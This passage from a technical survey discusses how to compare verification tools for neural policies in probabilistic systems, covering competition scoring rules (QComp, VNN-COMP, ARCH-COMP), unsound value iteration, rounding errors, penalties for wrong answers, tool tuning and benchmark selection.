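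| Katz and colleagues | continuous, plus the previous advisory | movements of both aircraft | 40 steps, built into the model | all cells with 40 seconds left |
| Vinzent and colleagues | bounded whole numbers | outcomes of actions | none | any combination of linear conditions |

The time limit is the easiest difference to remove. A modeller can add a step counter to a planning problem and end every run when the counter reaches k. PPA would then soundly solve the same problem as the tools with time limits, though it might have to split many groups on the counter. Removing the limit from the other tools is harder, because a model built forward for k steps does not cover later steps.

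A small number of start states is also manageable. A continuous tool could take each of the 202 six-block start states as a separate box of zero width. Transport has millions of start states, so the tool would need larger boxes. These would include impossible combinations of values, so an upper bound would remain valid but might rise to 1.

As with the queries that PPA sends to Marabou, treating whole numbers as real numbers keeps an upper bound valid but may loosen it. Rounding real numbers to discrete values can make the bound invalid. For example, if a model rounds the cart's position to the nearest tenth of a metre, it treats a cart at 4.98 as if it were at 5, where the network makes it retreat, although the network makes the real cart advance. To keep the bound valid, the modeller would have to include every action and next state possible from anywhere in the rounding interval, which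 means building the abstraction by hand. Even then, PPA accepts only linear updates, so the pendulum's motion would need further approximation.

Whether the abstraction preserves randomness depends on the source of that randomness. A fault that runs an action twice becomes an ordinary action with two outcomes, which keeps the probabilities intact. A random policy is harder for PPA, which requires that the network pick one action in each state and that outcomes have fixed probabilities. Letting the adversary choose among all the actions the policy might take gives a valid upper bound, but this bound ignores the policy's probabilities and will often be far too high. Replacing the random policy with one that always takes the most probable action isn't sound, as the Crazy Climber results showed.

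The planning problems also leave some choices open after the policy has acted, such as which gripper to use. The continuous tools have no input for such choices, but the models they send to the model checker already contain an adversary. A developer could add the open choices to these models and still get a valid upper bound, so this difference is more in the tools' input formats than in the method.

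## Scoring bounds fairly: precision classes and competition rules

Even when two tools accept the same problem, comparing them requires a scoring rule. One tool may prove a wide probability interval for every policy, while another computes the exact probability for some policies and gives no result for the rest. Organisers of tool competitions have had to write rules for such cases, and the choice of rule can change which tool ranks higher.

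### Three competitions

QComp compares general tools for probabilistic models. Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues report on the first edition in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*. Nine tools attempted 100 problems from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of fault trees, Petri nets, randomised programs, planning domains and other models. Every model in the collection has a JANI version, so a tool that reads JANI doesn't need a separate translator for each original language. The 2020 edition used the same 100 problems. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* that QComp moved on to more advanced problems for 2023, such as games and systems whose state is only partly visible. Six of that edition's ten categories included experiments, on between 3 and 229 problems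 each, and none of the ten covers neural policies.

VNN-COMP tests verifiers for neural networks. In a typical problem, the verifier must determine whether any small change to an image can alter how a network classifies it. Some benchmarks combine a controller and the system it controls into a single network, but none includes random events.

ARCH-COMP has a category for neural controllers of physical systems. In the 2026 edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The systems follow differential equations, and any uncertainty is modelled as a range or a free choice. One benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks similar to those verified by Katz and colleagues, who gave each of the pilot's possible responses a probability. The ARCH-COMP version instead lets the pilot choose any acceleration from a fixed set,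 so a tool can determine whether a collision is possible but not how likely it is.

| Competition | Neural networks | Probabilities | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| QComp | no | yes | no |
| VNN-COMP | yes | no | yes |
| ARCH-COMP, neural control | yes, as controllers | no | no |

None of the three covers neural policies in probabilistic systems, so Vinzent and colleagues had no standard problems or rules to adopt in 2026.

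ARCH-COMP has a practical reason not to rank its tools. They don't always solve exactly the same problem, and a ranking would hide differences that a report can describe. For instance, most of the controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold their output in between. One of the four tools, immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously, so it verifies a slightly different system.

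### Why value iteration can stop too early

QComp 2019 accepted a probability as correct if it was within 0.1% of the true value. Many of the tools used value iteration, and the participants agreed that these tools could all stop once no value had changed by more than one part in a million in a sweep.

A small change doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose a robot arm is waiting for a part. At each step it becomes unsafe with probability one in two million, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise keeps waiting. The two ways to stop waiting are equally likely, so the unsafety probability is 0.5. After n sweeps, value iteration has computed the probability of becoming unsafe within n steps:

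0.5 × (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ).

After about 693,000 sweeps, the estimate reaches 0.25. The next sweep adds 0.00000025, one millionth of the estimate, so the tool stops and returns about 0.25 when the true probability is 0.5. With a safety threshold of 0.3, the user would accept an unsafe policy.

The values start at 0 and rise, so they err on the low side. If the value exceeds the threshold, the policy is unsafe, apart from rounding errors, but the policy may still be unsafe if the value is below the threshold.

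Interval iteration fixes this by computing a second set of values from above. These start at 0 in states that can no longer become unsafe and at 1 everywhere else, and they fall with each sweep. In the example, the upper value after n sweeps is 0.5 × (1 + (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ). After 693,000 sweeps it is 0.75, so the user sees the interval [0.25, 0.75] and knows that the answer is not settled. If L and U are the lower and upper values for the start state, the tool can stop when

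U − L ≤ ε · L,

where ε is the relative error that the user allows. With ε = 10⁻⁶, this takes about 14.5 million sweeps in the example, or 21 times as many as the unsound rule. The upper values can also get stuck at 1 in loops that the adversary could leave but can choose to stay in forever. The tool therefore merges each such loop into a single state, as FRET does in PPA. Two newer methods, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration, give the same kind of guarantee with better performance.

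PPA's own search works down from 1, so stopping it early would leave an upper bound that is too loose but, apart from rounding errors, still valid.

### Grouping tools by their guarantees

*On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, the report on QComp 2020 by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, says that the 2019 rules in effect penalised tools for producing correct results, because the methods that guarantee a bound on the error are slower. QComp 2020 therefore had separate tracks for different kinds of guarantee. All the errors in the table are relative to the true value.

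| Track | Requirement | Tools entered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the exact fraction | 1 |
| Floating-point correct | a method that is exact except for rounding | 2 |
| ε-correct | always within 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
| Probably ε-correct | within 5%, with 95% probability | 7 |
| Often ε-correct | within 0.1%, but with no guarantee | 9 |
| Often ε-correct, 10 minutes | as precise as possible in the time | 7 |

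Only Storm entered the strictest track, and ordinary value iteration was good enough for the "often" track.

The choice of track affected how the tools compared. On Markov chains, the Modest toolset's statistical model checker, modes, solved 27 problems in the "probably" track and 19 in the "often" track, while PRISM solved 22 and 24. The "often" track reduces the allowed error by a factor of 50, which multiplies the number of simulation runs by about 2,500. PRISM's numerical methods are much less sensitive to the required precision.

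A method that is exact in theory can still return a wrong number because computers round. In the floating-point track, Modest's model checker gave nine incorrect results, and Storm gave three with its automatic settings and seven without them. Modest ran value iteration until the values stopped changing. On several models with loops, the values should keep changing forever, and they stopped only because the remaining changes were too small for the computer to represent.

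In the ε-correct track, where tools must guarantee a bound on their error, the same tools gave only one wrong answer, from Storm without its automatic settings.

### When rounding changes the action

Rounding can also change which action the policy picks, which can cause a much larger error. Suppose three neurons contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the score of "move", and "stop" scores 0.6. The policy moves only if "move" has the higher score. In exact arithmetic the scores are equal, so the policy stops.

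Standard 64-bit numbers can't store these fractions exactly, so the result depends on the order of addition. If the computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, the total is 0.6000000000000001 and the policy moves. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, the total is 0.6 and the policy stops. Two programs with identical weights can therefore run different policies.

If this happened at t = 3 in the block example, one program would make a fourth move, raising its unsafety probability from 0.028 to 0.0523. A verifier could compute either number exactly and still be wrong about the program that controls the robot. Encodings that round every neuron to a fixed precision, like those for Storm, PRISM and PET in 2026, introduce larger errors, so they can change the action in more states.

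VNN-COMP has faced the same problem with claimed counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) explains that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. Relaxing the constraints can make a true property fail, so one tool could prove the property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct.

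Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed version of a standard program. If the output also meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output misses those conditions by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline cases reproducible but don't settle which answer is mathematically right.

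For a probability bound, the verifier can instead allow for rounding in advance. It would let the adversary pick any action whose score is within a small margin of the highest. The bound would then hold for any program whose scores are off by less than half the margin. In the example, the verifier would allow both "move" and "stop" at t = 3 and return 0.0523, which is a looser bound than necessary for a program that in fact stops.

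### Penalties for wrong answers

VNN-COMP gives ten points for a correct answer, none for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being correct.

This discourages guessing, but a rewarded proof may still be unsound. The organisers usually don't know the true answer, and a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if the bounds it computes from the samples rule out a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Such answers can earn as many points as a proof, whereas QComp 2020 would have put the two kinds of answer in different tracks.

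Two benchmarks test for false proofs directly. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. SAT ReLU translates 100 logical formulas into networks, and its creator knows in advance which 50 of the formulas have a solution.

A similar penalty for bound intervals would be easy to define. An interval that excludes the true unsafety probability is wrong, however narrow it is. Without a penalty, a tool could score well on precision by always guessing a narrow interval.

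### The same results under different metrics

Suppose two tools attempt three verification problems. Tool A refines an abstraction and returns intervals. Tool B, a model checker, returns exact values until it runs out of memory.

| Problem | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | [0.25, 0.35] | 0.28 |
| Second policy | [0, 0.10] | 0.02 |
| Third policy | [0.95, 1] | out of memory |

Three reasonable metrics give different pictures of these results.

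| Metric | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems decided at a threshold of 0.5 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Problems solved to within 0.001 | 0 | 2 | B |
| Mean interval width, counting a failure as 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | A |

With a threshold of 0.5, tool A shows that the first two policies are safe and the third is not. Tool B's extra precision doesn't improve its score because 0.28 and 0.35 are on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, tool A could no longer decide the first problem, and the tools would tie at two each.

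The mean width of a tool's intervals is the fraction of threshold questions it would leave open, on average, if thresholds were picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. This is 8.3% for tool A and 33.3% for tool B. But engineers don't pick safety thresholds at random. If the failure probability must be below 0.03, tool B shows that the second policy is acceptable, while tool A doesn't settle the question. The intervals [0, 0.10] and [0.40, 0.50] score the same, although the first leaves open every threshold that is likely to matter.

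Relative precision has the opposite weakness. When the lower bound is 0, the rule U − L ≤ ε · L holds only if the upper bound is also 0. A verifier that proved the interval [0, 10⁻⁹] would fail for any ε, even though an engineer would probably be very happy with that result. This matters for PPA, whose lower bound stays at 0 until it confirms a real unsafe run.

A penalty for wrong answers could change the result again. Suppose tool B had rounded the first network, and the original policy's true unsafety probability were 0.31. At a threshold of 0.3, tool B would wrongly classify the policy as safe. Under VNN-COMP's points, tool B would score 10 − 150 = −140 overall, while tool A would leave that problem open and score 20.

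Real competitions have had similar reversals. In VNN-COMP 2026, Bright solved 2,048 problems in the main track and finished seventh, while NNV solved 1,991 and finished fifth. VNN-COMP scales the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, however many problems the benchmark has. A benchmark on classifying sentences has 1,080 problems, and one on control systems has 12. If the best tool solves every problem in both, one control problem is worth as much as 90 sentence problems. This rule favoured NNV, which had results on 19 benchmarks, compared with 11 for Bright. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes an alternative scoring scheme, under which NNV and another tool, nnenum, swapped places.

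It is valid to weight each benchmark equally, which rewards tools that handle many kinds of problem, or to weight each problem equally, which rewards tools that handle the most common kind. Problems are also unevenly distributed in the 2026 planning comparison, where 20 of the 32 come from Blocksworld and only four from Transport.

### Time and memory

VNN-COMP stopped giving a bonus for speed in 2025, so a tool that answers in one second gets the same points as one that answers just before the time limit. QComp instead plots running times. One kind of plot sorts each tool's solved problems from fastest to slowest, which shows how many it can solve within a given time. Budde and colleagues point out in the 2020 report that such a plot can hide a tool that is slow overall but much faster than the others on a few hard problems, so they also plot each tool's time on every problem against the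 best time of any other tool.

Both kinds of plot treat an unfinished run as a failure, even if the tool has already proved something useful. QComp 2020 tried to measure partial results with its ten-minute track, but the model checkers solved almost every problem exactly, so there were few partial results to compare. PRISM and ePMC couldn't enter because they had no way to return a partial result.

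The planning problems would suit such a track better, since half of PPA's runs didn't finish. The ranking would depend on when the intervals are measured, though. Suppose tool A narrows its interval to [0.2, 0.3] in ten minutes and then stops improving, while tool B returns nothing for two hours and then gives the exact value. Tool A leads after one hour and tool B after three. Recording the intervals at several times would show both results.

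Memory use is harder to score. Hahn and colleagues argue in the 2019 report that it is a poor measure of a tool's quality, because an ideal tool would use all available memory to save time on a hard problem. They gave every tool 12 GB and 30 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer and recorded which runs failed.

Any fixed limit still favours some methods over others. VNN-COMP addresses this by letting each team choose from several rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 options included one with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, and another with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools used the machine with the graphics processor. Under this rule, the model checkers in the planning comparison could have had 64 times as much memory as Vinzent and colleagues allowed, and PPA could have used a machine better suited to solver calls.

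ARCH-COMP runs every tool on the same hardware. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), teams submit their tools with all dependencies included, and an automated system runs them. This removes differences between computers, but some methods can still benefit more than others from the hardware used.

### Who may tune what

A user with a new model doesn't know which of a tool's settings will work best. QComp 2019 therefore let developers submit two commands for each problem, one with the default settings and one with settings chosen for that problem. On 43 problems that four model checkers all supported, PRISM solved 39 and Storm 37 with default settings. With tuned settings, PRISM solved 41 and Storm all 43. To find the best settings, the developers had to try all the engines beforehand, which most users wouldn't do.

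By 2020, Storm could choose an engine automatically based on features of the model, such as the number of components and the range of its variables. With default settings, this raised the number of problems Storm solved from 36 to 42 of 43 problems in the ε-correct track, matching its developers' hand-picked settings. However, the 2020 competition reused the 2019 problems, so developers had had a year to study them. Storm's developers limited the choice to four engines to reduce the risk of overfitting to known problems.

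In VNN-COMP 2025, participants had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test problems. This prevents tuning to individual problems, but a team can still tune to a benchmark whose general form it knows. NNV's developers, for example, adapt their approach to each benchmark.

In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues tried several engines for most of the model checkers, which is closer to the tuned setting than the default one. This favored the model checkers, although the comparison included only one style of network encoding.

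### The cost of the encoding

VNN-COMP corrects for a tool's startup time. The organisers run each tool on tiny networks, take the shortest time as its overhead, and adjust the time limits to match. In 2026 the overheads ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. The correction is fair for time spent loading software, but no such correction can remove the slowdown from a poor encoding, which affects the whole run.

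Relusplitter, one of the 2026 benchmarks, shows how large that effect can be. It turns an existing network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. To do this, it changes neurons whose ReLU could only be active, or only inactive, so that both cases become possible. The question and the correct answer stay the same.

Other benchmarks put network verifiers in much the same position as the model checkers in 2026. One uses networks made up of several parallel paths. Many tools accept only ordinary layered networks, so the benchmark stacks the paths into large layers in which most weights are zero. Another checks predictions about a power grid. The older specification format couldn't express the trigonometric functions in the grid's equations, so the benchmark's creators built the equations into the network.

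A comparison between PPA and a model checker could count encoding time separately from solving time, but someone still has to choose the encoding. If the aim is to compare what a user gets today, the obvious encoding is reasonable, and its effect on performance should count in the result. If the aim is to compare algorithms, each tool's developers should be free to choose the representation. The time PPA spends building its abstraction should count in either case, because PPA has to build a new abstraction for every policy, whereas a translator from networks to PRISM's language only has to be written once.

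In two months, two researchers used the AI coding agent Claude Code to create Vibecheck, which placed second in VNN-COMP 2026. Trying several network encodings for each model checker should therefore take much less work than it did a few years ago.

### Choosing the problems

The organisers of a competition can decide the result in advance by choosing the problems. Suppose two tools each solve 60 out of 100 problems. Both solve 30, each solves another 30 that the other cannot, and neither solves the remaining 10. If the organisers remove every problem that the second tool can solve, perhaps because they consider those problems too easy, 40 remain. The first tool solves 30 of these and the second solves none.

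Removing Racetrack from the planning benchmarks had a similar effect on enumeration. VNN-COMP benchmarks also leave out easy cases, usually to keep the set challenging. One image benchmark excludes images for which a standard attack found a counterexample or a simple verification method found a proof, so the share of the remaining problems that a tool solves doesn't show how often it would succeed on ordinary images.

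Filtering can also put a strong tool at a disadvantage. Another benchmark contains 60 problems selected by how long α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, took on them. α,β-CROWN had failed to finish 18 of them within 1,000 seconds. A tool with the same overall ability might do better on this set because different problems are hard for it.

α,β-CROWN's developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, one of them with outside collaborators. The tool scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points, so it averaged at least 96.7 on the other 17 benchmarks, even if it got full marks on those seven. Its high score therefore doesn't depend on its developers' own benchmarks.

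Competitions reduce this bias by involving several groups in choosing the benchmarks. For QComp 2019, each participant submitted a list of challenging problems, and the organisers favoured those that several participants wanted. For each tool, the final set included problems that suited it and problems proposed by developers of competing tools. In VNN-COMP, a benchmark enters the main track if at least half the participants vote for it.

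These methods balance the interests of participants, so they protect an approach only if someone who uses it takes part. They also tend to favour general tools. STAMINA, a tool for very large and infinite systems, entered QComp 2020, but only three of the 100 problems were of a kind it supported, and none of those had infinitely many states. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that ARCH-COMP's choice of benchmarks may also favour some tools.

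A simple baseline can show whether a set of problems is too easy. VNN-COMP 2026 included SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample with a standard attack and then makes two quick attempts at a proof. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 46%. For planning problems, a program that runs the network on every reachable state could serve as this baseline, provided the organisers keep and report the problems it solves.

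Progress from year to year is harder to measure because more difficult problems keep replacing easy ones. QComp could compare 2019 with 2020 because it used the same problems and the same computer in both years. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks for tracking progress, but only as an idea for future competitions. A fixed set of problems makes improvement visible but gives developers time to tune their tools to it, so a competition would also need new problems to check that the improvement extends beyond the fixed set.
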